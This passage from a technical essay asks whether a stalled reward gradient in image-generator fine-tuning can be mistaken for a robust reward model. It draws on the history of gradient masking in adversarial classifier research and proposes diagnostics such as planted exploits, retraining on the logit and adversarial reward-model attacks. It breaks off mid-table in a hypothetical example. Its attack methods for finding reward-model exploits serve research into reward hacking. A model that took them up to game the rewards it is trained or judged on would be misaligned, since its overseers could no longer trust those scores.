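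Human judgements suggest the opposite. Annotators preferred the paper's main method, PG-OT, to the separate-constraints version in 69% of comparisons and to one of the weighted sums in 80%. The separate-constraints version therefore did better against PG-OT than that weighted sum did, but the annotators didn't compare the two directly. The squared loss also changed the balance between the four rewards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of flattening.

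### Exploits below the cap

A cap can't prevent hacking that happens before the score reaches it. In the FLUX experiment, people rated the ReFL images lower after HPSv2.1 had risen by only 0.009. To avoid that drop in ratings, the cap would have had to be almost at the starting score, which would also have blocked most of the improvement training was meant to bring. With PickScore as the video reward, early stopping could not help, since even the best checkpoint was worse than the original generator.

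Differences between prompts make a single cap harder to set. Suppose the highest score an image can get without exploiting the reward model is 0.28 for one prompt and 0.36 for another, and the cap is 0.32. For the first prompt, the generator can reach the cap only by exploiting the reward model. For the second, the gradient vanishes at the cap even though the image could still improve. A separate cap for each prompt would help, but estimating these caps requires images that aren't reward-hacked.

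Another kind of safeguard instead checks the images for signs of hacking. Ba and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect images at fixed intervals during training. When it detected early signs of collapse, the system removed the responsible reward model and returned to an earlier checkpoint. The team checked early because a run is hard to recover once hacking is well under way. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases.

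Shen, Li and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their method, SRPO, scores each image twice, once against the prompt with wanted words such as "realistic" added and once with unwanted words added, then trains on the difference. Any bias that raises both scores equally cancels out. After training, the ordinary HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.289, but the share of images rated excellent overall rose from 5.3% to 29.4%.

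## Has a stalled gradient been taken for a robust model?

Researchers have mistaken a stalled gradient for robustness several times in image classifiers. Defences proposed between 2015 and 2024 seemed to resist attack only because the attacker's gradient had stopped being useful, and other researchers then broke them with a better gradient. For image reward models, a limited search found no paper that makes the same mistake. RewardDance comes closest, but it bases its argument on the spread of the rewards, not on a stalled gradient.

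### Defensive distillation

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels, much as direct reward fine-tuning follows the gradient of a score. Gradient masking occurs when this gradient is useless to the attacker even though adversarial examples still exist.

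The best-known case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as protection. They trained a classifier with a softmax that divides its logits z by a temperature T:

```
p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)
```

They then trained a second network of the same design on the probabilities from the first one, again at temperature T, and set T back to 1 for normal use. With T = 100, the success rate of their attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

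The gradients had shrunk too. Distillation at T = 100 raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues took this to mean that the network had become smoother around its inputs, so an attacker would need to change an image more to fool the network.

They supported this reading by differentiating the softmax:

```
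∂p_i/∂x = (1/T) · p_i · Σ_l p_l · (∂z_i/∂x − ∂z_l/∂x)
```

For fixed logits, a higher T makes the gradient smaller. They expected the lower sensitivity to persist after T returned to 1, because the weights stay the same, but said this needed further formal analysis.

However, the logits don't stay fixed, because the network has to learn logits about 100 times larger than usual to give confident answers at T = 100. When T goes back to 1, these logits are no longer divided by 100, and the softmax ends up deep in its flat region. A gap of 5 between two logits becomes a gap of 500, where the slope is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The float32 format they used can't hold a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the slope is stored as zero. In the terms used earlier for reward models, distillation had raised the feature sensitivity while the head slope collapsed.

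In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the logits had grown. The average sum of their absolute values was 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax restored the gradient. With this change and two smaller ones, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts against the distilled network and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack to the distilled network, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it gives no sign that distillation added protection.

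A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, left the softmax out altogether. Their new attack minimises the size of the change to the image plus a constant times this function of the logits:

```
f(x) = max( largest other logit − target logit, 0 )
```

When f reaches zero, the target class has the highest logit (or ties for it). The attack succeeded 100% of the time against distilled networks, under each of three measures of image change. Distillation made the attack somewhat harder, raising the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered CIFAR-10 images from 0.33 to 0.60. But this fell far short of the near-immunity that the original success rates suggested.

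### Probabilities and logits as attack targets

The same paper reports an experiment close to the head swap that nobody has published for image reward models. Carlini and Wagner attacked an undistilled MNIST classifier with seven objectives, using the same optimiser and search for the constant. With randomly chosen target classes, attacks on the gap between two classes' probabilities succeeded on 44% to 74% of attempts, depending on how the attack kept pixel values in range. Attacks on the gap between the same two classes' logits always succeeded, as did attacks on the log-probability, whose slope is close to 1 when the target class starts out improbable.

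They attribute the difference to the shape of the softmax. Between an original image and its adversarial version, the target logit rises almost in a straight line, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. Because the attack also penalises the size of the change, it needs a huge constant in front of the probability term to leave the flat part. Once the slope recovers, that constant makes the steps far too greedy. Adam couldn't correct this imbalance between the two terms, just as it couldn't with a drift penalty in fine-tuning.

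This is better evidence about pixel gradients than either 2026 comparison of probabilities and logits, neither of which used a frozen image model. But the attack optimises one image at a time, without a generator, so it doesn't show how much swapping the head would help when one set of weights generates thousands of images.

Attacking the logits isn't always enough either. The logit version of the original pixel attack also failed on distilled networks. It weighted every logit equally, so it could reject a useful pixel because changing it would also raise the logit of a class the network had no chance of predicting. Similarly, raising the raw logit of "Yes" in a vision-language reward model doesn't raise the probability of "Yes" if the other tokens' logits rise as much, a problem that using the log-odds avoids.

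Saturation doesn't explain everything distillation did. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to vanishing gradients too, but dividing the logits by T did not make the attack work, and they could not say why. Even so, a stronger attack fooled the networks easily.

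### Obfuscated gradients in later defences

Other defences had the same weakness for different reasons. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's name for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. It comes in three kinds:

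- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a non-differentiable step or causes numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one evaluation to the next, because the defence adds randomness.
- **Exploding and vanishing gradients** arise when the defence passes an image through a network many times in a row.

Attacks designed to get around these problems broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy on attacked images to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partially, reducing it to 55%. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and their accuracies under attack were 47% and 15%. A gradient attack can therefore also fail because a model really is more robust.

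A reward head whose slope has rounded to zero fits the description of a shattered gradient. The long sampling chain of a diffusion model resembles the repeated network passes in the classifier defences, but those passes were part of the model under attack. The sampling chain is part of the generator, which is in the attacker's position in direct reward fine-tuning. A stall caused by the chain therefore gives no information about the reward model, and fine-tuning through a shorter chain might easily exploit the same reward model.

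The classifier case that looks most like a stalled reward curve comes from differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise to them so that a network reveals little about any single training record. Tursynbek and colleagues attacked privately trained MNIST classifiers and found settings in which the attack's success rate levelled off below 100%. They concluded that private training could improve robustness as well as privacy.

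Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, reproduced the plateau that other researchers had read as resistance to attack. With a lot of noise and loose clipping, the attack's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps. The plateau disappeared when they trained a different network design with the same privacy settings. They attribute the plateau to gradient masking, and their results from a wider set of attacks, including one that uses no gradients, suggest that private training makes classifiers less robust.

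### A recurrence in 2024

Researchers were still making this mistake in 2024, despite the warnings. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from that year, shows a classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first repeated the original test with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The classifier still labelled 62% of attacked images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

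They then adapted the attack to the defence by averaging the gradient over many random draws of the noise, and by replacing the unusual rule for combining predictions with a plain average while searching for adversarial examples. The resulting images cut accuracy to 11% and 14% against the unmodified defence. Each figure comes from 100 test images, with a standard deviation of about two points over repeated runs. These results correct a bug in an earlier version of their attack that allowed changes ten times too large.

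The defence had seemed to pass an informal check for gradient masking. Following the gradient towards "cat" from a blank image produced cat-like features, so the gradient carried meaningful information. Zhang and colleagues point out that many robust models have this property, but that having it doesn't make a model robust. Similarly, if a training run produces attractive pictures, the reward gradient was useful for at least part of the run, but the reward model may still have exploits that the run didn't reach.

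Masked gradients can be large. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained only against a one-step attack. Under that attack, it labelled 77% of images correctly, compared with 71% of unaltered images. Under a 25-step attack of the same size, it got none right. The loss of such networks rose steeply beside each image and then fell again, so the gradient was large but pointed in the wrong direction. Gomes notes that other researchers have likened this to reward hacking, because the network learned to weaken the attack used in training instead of becoming harder to fool.

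A frozen reward model can't learn to do this during fine-tuning, but one that keeps training on the generator's newest outputs might in principle.

### Differences between attacking a classifier and training a generator

A stalled generator is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on a classifier, because the attack can tailor its changes to each image. A generator has to raise the average score over many prompts with one set of weights, often through a small adapter, so it can fail to learn an exploit that a direct search over pixels would find quickly.

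Robustness also means different things in the two settings. Classifier defences are meant to keep labels correct only within a small distance of the original image, whereas a generator's outputs can move as far as its training allows. A reward model could be insensitive to tiny pixel changes and still give the highest score to every image with a certain colour cast. Kim and Sim's sharpness measure covers only the small changes, and they infer robustness from runs in which held-out scores rose, not from a run that stalled.

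A successful attack is also harder to recognise on a reward model than on a classifier. A wrong label proves that the classifier was fooled, but a high reward counts as an exploit only if the picture doesn't deserve it.

### RewardDance and the spread of rewards

RewardDance meets most of the conditions for repeating the classifier mistake of taking a stalled gradient for a robust model. Wu, Gao and colleagues introduced this family of reward models in September 2025, with sizes from 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each is a vision-language model that receives a prompt, a new image and a reference image. The reward is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better, so the head can saturate. They trained image and video generators on this reward with ReFL.

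However, they based their argument on the variance of the reward over a sliding window of 1,000 training iterations, not on a stall. With the 26-billion-parameter model, the variance stayed high until late in training, while with the two smallest models the rewards settled into a narrow band. They interpret a narrow band as mode collapse, in which the generator produces uniform, high-scoring images. The abstract describes the high variance of the large models as "proving their resistance to hacking".

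The trouble with this argument is that the variance of a probability depends on its average. Let r be a reward between 0 and 1 with average m. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 can't make it larger, so:

```
r² ≤ r,  and therefore  E[r²] ≤ m
variance = E[r²] − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)
```

The bound shrinks to zero as the average approaches 1:

| Average reward m | Largest possible variance | Largest possible standard deviation |
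|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.03 |

Reaching the bound would require every reward to be exactly 0 or 1. For rewards that lie close together, the sigmoid compresses the spread even more. Suppose that two reward models both give half of the images a logit 0.5 above the average and the other half a logit 0.5 below it. If the average logit is 1 for one model and 4 for the other, their rewards are:

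| Average logit | Lower reward | Higher reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.818 | 0.0095 |
| 4 | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.00008 |

The variances differ by a factor of more than 100, although both models separate the images equally well and the example contains no evidence about which is easier to exploit. Two reward models of different sizes could differ this way simply because one produces more confident outputs.

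### How the reference image sets the variance

In RewardDance, the reference image also affects the average reward. For each prompt, the original generator makes several candidates, and the reward model ranks them through pairwise comparisons. Suppose the reward model ranks images consistently and the references come from 16 candidates. Before fine-tuning, a new image from the same generator is equally likely to take any of the 17 places in the ranking. It beats the best candidate with probability 1/17 and the second best with probability 2/17, so it wins about 9% of comparisons with the top two. It wins about 91% of comparisons with the bottom two.

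If the "yes" probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the average reward starts at about 0.09 with strong references and about 0.91 with weak ones. With strong references, the average passes through 0.5 as the generator improves, so the maximum possible variance rises and then falls. With weak references, the average starts above 0.5, so the maximum can only fall as the reward climbs. The same reward model could therefore look resistant or collapsed under the variance test, depending on the choice of references.

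Wu, Gao and colleagues did compare references, but for this test they report human judgements rather than variances. Training Seedream 3.0, ByteDance's image generator, against the best two of 16 candidates gave an alignment score of 83.6, compared with 80.6 for the worst two. Saturation would produce such a gap, because a reference that is easy to beat puts the reward near 1, where the gradient is small. But a good reference may also give the reward model more information about what a good image looks like, which is closer to the paper's own explanation.

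### What else the variance contains

The variance over a window of 1,000 iterations also includes any trend in the reward, even if all the images in each iteration score the same. A steady rise from 0.6 to 0.8 across the window gives a standard deviation of 0.058. A reward model whose score is still rising will therefore show more variance than one whose score has levelled off.

The window also mixes prompts. Apart from any trend over time, its variance has two parts:

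```
total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance of the prompt averages
```

If some prompts are harder than others, total reward variance can stay high even when the generator produces a single image for each prompt. So high variance doesn't rule out mode collapse, and it doesn't rule out reward hacking either. A generator that exploits the reward model on half of its prompts might score 0.95 on those and 0.3 on the rest, for a standard deviation of 0.325, which is large enough to look healthy.

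Comparing different heads by their variance is even less reliable. At 2 billion parameters, Wu, Gao and colleagues compare a "yes" probability with a regression head, which outputs an ordinary number, and interpret the larger variance of the "yes" reward as robustness. But the scale of a regression score is arbitrary after training. Multiplying the score by 10 would multiply its variance by 100 without changing the ranking of the images.

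This shows that the large reward models' variance is a poor measure of how easy they are to hack, though it doesn't show that they are easy to hack. High variance may still be useful, because a "yes" probability that still varies has not saturated for every image, so the generator is still receiving a gradient.

### Better images from larger reward models

The human evaluations are much stronger evidence for RewardDance than the variance. Evaluators checked whether each image showed the key elements of its prompt. The table gives the resulting alignment scores for two generators trained with ReFL, and for one that used the reward model only to select promising images during sampling:

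| Size of reward model | FLUX.1-dev, trained | Seedream 3.0, trained | Seedream 3.0, selection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| 2 billion | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| 4 billion | 72.2 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| 8 billion | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| 26 billion | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

Alignment rose with the size of the reward model, except for a small dip for FLUX at 4 billion parameters. If the trained generators had only been exploiting the reward model, people should not have seen this improvement.

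The selection results help to separate a reward model's accuracy from the quality of its gradients. During selection, the reward model compares unfinished images and discards the less promising ones, and the generator's weights don't change. Only the order of the scores matters, so a flat head does little harm. Alignment still rose steadily with reward model size, which suggests that the larger models ranked images more accurately. They also predicted human choices better on outside datasets, with accuracy rising from 69.1% for the smallest model to 80.9% for the largest.

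With 8-billion-parameter reward models that see no reference image, replacing a regression head with a "yes" probability also raised alignment, from 70.8 to 71.6 for FLUX and from 80.7 to 81.0 for Seedream. These differences are small, and changing the head affected how the reward model was trained too, but using a head that can saturate did not visibly hinder fine-tuning.

High prompt alignment doesn't rule out reward hacking, because an image can contain everything the prompt asks for and still have waxy skin or garish colours, which are typical results of over-optimising a preference score. The evaluations also cover only the finished generators, so they don't show whether quality peaked earlier in training.

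The alignment scores cast doubt on the idea that low variance means hacking. The two smallest reward models had the narrowest bands, yet the generators trained on them were still better aligned than the originals. FLUX gained 5.4 points with the 2-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 6.6 with the largest. Mode collapse could still have reduced variety in ways the alignment scores don't show.

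Papernot and colleagues mistakenly inferred robustness from a classifier's vanishing gradient. The RewardDance criterion would lead to the opposite mistake. A run whose rewards had bunched together near 1 would count as hacked, even if its images were good and the sigmoid alone had compressed the scores. Saturation would therefore make a reward model look worse, and a head that stayed near 0.5 would look better.

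### HPSv3's claim of less hacking

*HPSv3* also claims that its preference model, released in 2025 with an unbounded score, leads to less reward hacking. To support this, it trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately on four reward models, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3, for 300 iterations each. In the sample images, training on HPSv2 often added pointless accessories, spots of light and objects that the prompt didn't mention, while training on HPSv3 did so much less.

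A stalled reward gradient can't explain this claim, because the model was trained with DanceGRPO, a policy-gradient method. The evidence is direct because people checked the images for reward hacking, but it consists of selected examples, without counts or blind ratings.

A bigger problem is that 300 iterations may represent different amounts of optimisation for different reward models. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compares training on a single reward with and without a KL penalty. The penalty mostly slowed training, and the two runs showed similar hacking once they had reached similar rewards. A reward model could likewise look resistant to hacking at iteration 300 because the generator learns from it more slowly.

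HPSv2 and HPSv3 scores have different scales, so their runs can't be compared at equal reward. A fairer test would compare generators that had moved equally far from the original, or follow each run until its images deteriorated. Without such a test, the HPSv3 result shows only that there was less hacking after a fixed number of steps, and the same exploits might still appear later.

HPSv3 predicts human preferences better than its predecessor, HPSv2. It matched people's choices on 76.9% of pairs in its own test set, compared with 65.3% for HPSv2, and on 85.4% of pairs in the older HPSv2 test set, compared with 83.3%. But neither test set contains images optimised to exploit HPSv3's errors, so these results can't show how it behaves when used as a training reward.

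Other researchers use HPSv3 to evaluate models trained on a different reward, which is less demanding than using it as the training reward. In *GARDO* (2025), a policy-gradient run without a KL penalty achieved a high training reward but did poorly on diversity, HPSv3 and an aesthetic score, which exposed the reward hacking. HPSv3 can help expose hacking as long as it lacks the particular flaw that the generator exploited, even if it couldn't withstand being trained against.

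### Why there may be no documented case

A limited search found no papers that infer an image reward model's robustness from a stalled run, and no published replies to RewardDance's variance argument. Mistaking a stalled gradient for robustness is therefore a plausible risk with good precedent in classifiers, but not a documented error in image reward modelling.

The literature has no reported case of a stalled gradient being mistaken for a robust model, perhaps partly because the reward models in common use barely saturate, so researchers see reward hacking more often than stalled gradients.

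Some cases may also be missing from the published literature. Papers on reward fine-tuning usually present a method that raises the score, and a stalled run is more likely to be reported as a failed baseline or not reported at all. A team choosing between reward models could still prefer the one whose score its generator failed to raise, and that decision would not appear in a paper.

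## How can a robust reward model be told from a stalled optimiser?

A stall is evidence of robustness only if the run would probably have found an exploit had one existed. Researchers can check this by searching for exploits with a method that avoids the suspected fault, or by planting a known exploit and seeing whether the original search finds it. Both ideas come from work on image classifiers. No study appears to have applied them together to an image reward model, so the versions described below are largely inferred.

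### The classifier checks

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of a bad gradient and not because the classifier is robust:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | More steps should only help, so the longer attack is probably stuck |
| An attack without gradients beats one with gradients | The gradient attack has strictly more information |
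| An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails | It could simply turn the image into one of another class |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | A working gradient attack should find them first |
| A looser limit does not raise the success rate | Every change allowed under the tighter limit is still allowed |

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends comparing attacks image by image, because an average can hide the images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. It also suggests doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate stays the same. Gradient attacks on common image datasets usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, whereas gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Most gradient-free attacks compare confidence values, so they fail if the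 classifier thresholds its outputs. They also do poorly against classifiers that add randomness.

An attack can pass the step-doubling check even when a different attack would lower accuracy further. In *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) attacked their CIFAR-10 classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the perturbation limit. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy only from 80.7% to 78.2%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered it to 71.8% in 100 steps.

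### A defence that passed every check

Many papers came to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence did not mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network. Its inventors had reported none of the five signs.

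Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. Under a ten-step attack, the noise raised accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. They recommend adding this averaged attack to the checks, but warn that some masking may still go unnoticed.

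Gomes reports similarly cautionary results for a published defence called Feature Scatter. Its accuracy was 67.5% under a 25-step PGD attack and almost the same, 67.0%, under a gradient-free attack. The one-step attack was weaker, a looser limit lowered accuracy, and the unlimited attack always succeeded. Four of the five checks therefore looked normal or nearly so, yet the AutoAttack suite cut accuracy to 39%.

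A robust reward model can also fail some of these checks. Carlini and colleagues call their own, longer list neither necessary nor sufficient, since some of the strongest defences then known did not meet every item on it.

### Planting an exploit

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test whether an attack is strong enough to support a claim of robustness. For each test image, they sample some points close to it and others at the edge of the permitted distance. They keep the classifier's feature network but train a new last layer to separate the two groups. Every point at the edge is then an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that can't find any is too weak.

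They also run a random search with about the same number of queries to make sure the planted examples are not too easy to find. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

A version for reward models could add a bonus to the logit for something harmless that the generator can easily produce, such as a green tint. The bonus would be near zero for ordinary images at first and would pass through the same reward head. Training would then resume from the stalled generator. If the generator never learns the tint, the original stall is not evidence that the reward model lacks natural exploits of similar size and difficulty. If it does learn the tint, the optimiser can find exploits at least when they are that easy. The test requires one more training run.

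The modified model needs to keep its logits in the original range. Zimmermann and colleagues rescale their new layer to match that range, because very large or small logits can defeat a weak attack. If planting the exploit also moved a saturated reward back to the steep part of the sigmoid, it would remove the saturation that the test is meant to detect.

### Measuring the gradient on both sides of the head

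The test that needs the least compute is to log the head slope, p(1 − p), separately from the gradient of the logit z with respect to the image. This takes one backward pass through the reward model and none through the sampler. If the slope is tiny but the logit's gradient is about as large as it was early in training, the head has saturated. An automatic alarm may miss this. The check in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) flags a gradient of exactly zero, so a head slope of 0.0099 would not trigger it.

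If the logit's gradient is also small, the features may be insensitive to anything that would exploit the reward model, or the feature network may be masking its gradient. A large gradient is also inconclusive, because its direction may be useless.

To check the direction, Gomes compares the changes made by a one-step and a ten-step attack. Their cosine similarity was 0.07 for a network with masked gradients and 0.72 for one trained against a many-step attack. But it was also 0.06 for an undefended network, so a low value shows only that the first step poorly predicts the direction of the ten-step change.

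A similar test for a reward model is to take a few small steps in pixel space and check whether the logit rises about as much as its gradient predicts. If the reward model uses dropout or random crops, the gradient should be averaged over several draws, as in the attack on noise injection.

### Retraining on the logit

If saturation caused the stall, training on the logit z instead of the probability p should make the reward improve again. The logit worked better in both published comparisons, one in video and one in text, but neither used a frozen image reward model.

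Restarting from the stalled weights usually resets Adam's running averages, which alone could end the stall, so the test needs a control. Two runs should start from those weights with fresh averages, one still optimising p and the other switching to z. Each needs its own search over learning rates and drift penalties, so the test takes several training runs.

If the logit rises only in the z run, the stall was probably caused by saturation in the head. If neither run makes progress, the head may still be saturated, but something else is also preventing progress. For example, a long sampling chain could be degrading the gradient with either reward.

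### Searching without the reward gradient

Best-of-n, the simplest gradient-free search, generates n images for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no training and works even when the reward head is flat, as long as the scores have not rounded to the same number. It can miss rare exploits, however. If one image in 1,000 is an exploit, 100 samples will include one only about 10% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 samples.

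The best of 100 images will almost always score higher than the generator's average, so this gap is not evidence that the optimiser stalled. A fair comparison uses the best images from equally large samples of the original and fine-tuned generators. If the original's best images score higher, training failed to reach images that the generator could already make.

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about rare images and instead uses the reward gradient to adjust the sampler's noise, one image at a time. An earlier noise-search method, DNO, raised the aesthetic score for the prompt "generate an image of a fly", but the image did not show a fly. Noise search doesn't change the generator's weights, so it can reveal exploits that a small adapter failed to learn. It still needs a gradient through the head and the sampler, and to find exploits it should maximise the logit.

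A policy gradient does not require backpropagating through the reward model or the sampler. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model*, describe its estimates as unbiased but noisier than those of backpropagation. If a policy gradient finds a higher logit than direct fine-tuning did, that is evidence that the direct optimiser had stalled. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the reward model is robust, because the policy gradient may only have needed more samples.

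### Finite-difference flow optimisation

A method from March 2026 sits between best-of-n and a policy gradient. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, generate two images from the same starting noise, adding a little randomness along the way so that details differ. Call the images x and x̂ and the reward R. Leaving out constants, the training signal is:

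```
Δx = x̂ − x          ΔR = R(x̂) − R(x)
direction = ΔR · Δx / ‖Δx‖²
```

This direction always points from the lower-scoring image to the higher-scoring one. For nearby images, ΔR is about equal to the reward gradient times Δx, so a small move in this direction changes the reward in proportion to (ΔR)²/‖Δx‖², which is never negative. Training then shifts the generator's velocity in this direction at every denoising step, on the assumption that a change made midway will mostly carry through to the finished image. No gradient passes through the reward model or the sampling chain.

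Saturation can still weaken the method's training signal. One of the paper's rewards subtracts a vision-language model's "No" logit from its "Yes" logit, applies a sigmoid to the difference, and multiplies the result, p, by 100. The same small change in the logit difference produces a training signal about 25 times weaker around p = 0.99 than around p = 0.5. Adam may offset some of this weakening, but a diagnostic run should use the logit difference itself as R.

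It would also be a mistake to blame the head whenever this method beats a direct one. On PickScore, whose cosine head barely saturates, it reached a higher score than ReFL. An ablation suggests why. McAllister and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a mix of PickScore and the vision-language reward, and measured prompt alignment on a separate benchmark:

| Training signal | Best alignment score |
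|---|---|
| Finite difference | 84.25 |
| True reward gradient at the finished image, applied at every step | 83.73 |
| True reward gradient, backpropagated through the sampler | 68.78 |

The true reward gradient worked almost as well as the finite difference. Most of the damage came from sending it back through the sampler.

The same three runs would be a good way to diagnose a stall. If only the finite-difference run makes progress, the reward model's gradient is at fault. If both runs that avoid the sampler's gradient make progress, the fault is in the sampling chain. These runs take substantial compute, since each finite-difference epoch generates 864 images and the ablations ran for up to 1,000 epochs.

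### Images optimised against another reward model

Transfer attacks find adversarial examples on one classifier and try them on another. Carlini and colleagues recommend using these attacks to test models that may mask gradients, because the attacker never has to optimise over the masked model.

One way to test a reward model on which fine-tuning stalled is to fine-tune the same generator on a different reward until people judge the images to be hacked, then score those images with the first reward model. Scoring takes only a forward pass per image, and teams often have hacked images left over from earlier experiments. High scores show that the first reward model has exploits and that a fine-tuned copy of the generator can produce them.

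Low scores are weaker evidence because the two reward models may have different flaws. Carlini and colleagues advise attacking a substitute as similar to the target as possible. Here, that would be a reward model with the same feature network and training data but an unbounded score.

### Longer runs and restarts

Restarts can reveal a bad local maximum. For attacks on classifiers, Carlini and colleagues mention at least ten random starting points. Ten full fine-tuning runs may take too much compute, but varying more than the seed helps, for example the adapter's rank, its starting weights or the number of steps that carry the gradient.

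Agreement between restarts is only weak evidence that the reward model is robust. Runs that maximise the same saturated p will all slow down at about the same score, because the slope p(1 − p) depends only on p, so ten such stalls provide little more evidence than one.

The convergence test also needs to be run on the logit. Pintor and colleagues treat an attack as unfinished if its loss has improved by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps. If a run has climbed from p = 0.5 to 0.99, a further rise in the logit from 4.6 to 5.3 would be 13% of the logit's range but only 1% of the probability's.

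Researchers should also keep images from the whole run. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular attack libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier. A generator could likewise produce images that exploit the reward model midway through the run but stop producing them before the final evaluation.

### What counts as an exploit

A higher score might simply belong to a better picture, so an exploit also needs a low judgement from a held-out evaluator.

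Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, state this as a criterion for language models. Let y₁ be the response under suspicion and y₂ another response to the same prompt. The attack succeeds if:

```
r_target(y₁) > r_target(y₂)     and     r_gold(y₁) < r_gold(y₂)
```

r_target is the reward model under attack, and r_gold stands for human values. In the synthetic experiments, r_gold is a larger reward model; elsewhere, people or language-model judges fill that role. Two similar responses can meet the criterion by chance, so the synthetic experiments also use a stricter version. The suspect response must score above the original model's average on r_target and at least 1.96 standard deviations below that model's average on r_gold.

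For images, y₂ could come from the original generator, and blind human ratings could replace r_gold. Bukharin and colleagues did not test this adaptation.

Their results also show how little ordinary training may reveal. They first trained a language model simply to maximise the target reward, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. On test prompts it produced exploits 7.6% of the time, or 1.3% by the stricter criterion. They then trained an attacker that also tried to score badly on a second reward model:

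```
attack reward = r_target − λ · r_other     if r_target > T
                r_target − C               otherwise
```

T is the original model's average reward for the prompt, λ sets the weight of the second model, and C is a constant large enough that the second case is always worse. This attacker succeeded on 100% of test prompts by both criteria, so the exploits existed even though maximising the reward had mostly failed to find them.

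This objective suits a run stalled at p = 0.99 particularly well, because the score can barely rise further and the objective tests whether a bad picture can keep a score that high. With T set to 0.99, the attack can follow the second reward model's gradient and only has to keep the target's score above the threshold, so the target's flat head is hardly an obstacle. If p falls below the threshold, the attack can use the logit's gradient to raise it again. A third evaluator has to make the final judgement, because the attack may find pictures that the second reward model wrongly scores low.

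### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a team fine-tunes an image generator to maximise a vision-language model's probability of "yes", and the average reward stops rising at p = 0.99. The average logit is 4.6, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.0099, or 4% of its maximum. In a blind comparison, raters prefer the fine-tuned generator's images to the original's 62% of the time, so the run has not obviously ended in reward hacking.

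Every column below begins with that same stall. The human ratings in the last row are based on 200 comparisons, so their standard error is about three points.

| Reading | Exploits behind a saturated head | Exploits behind a bad sampling chain | Better images behind a saturated head | No exploit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit's gradient at the image, compared with the start of training | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
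| Highest average logit from five restarts on p | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Average logit after retraining on z | 9.1 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
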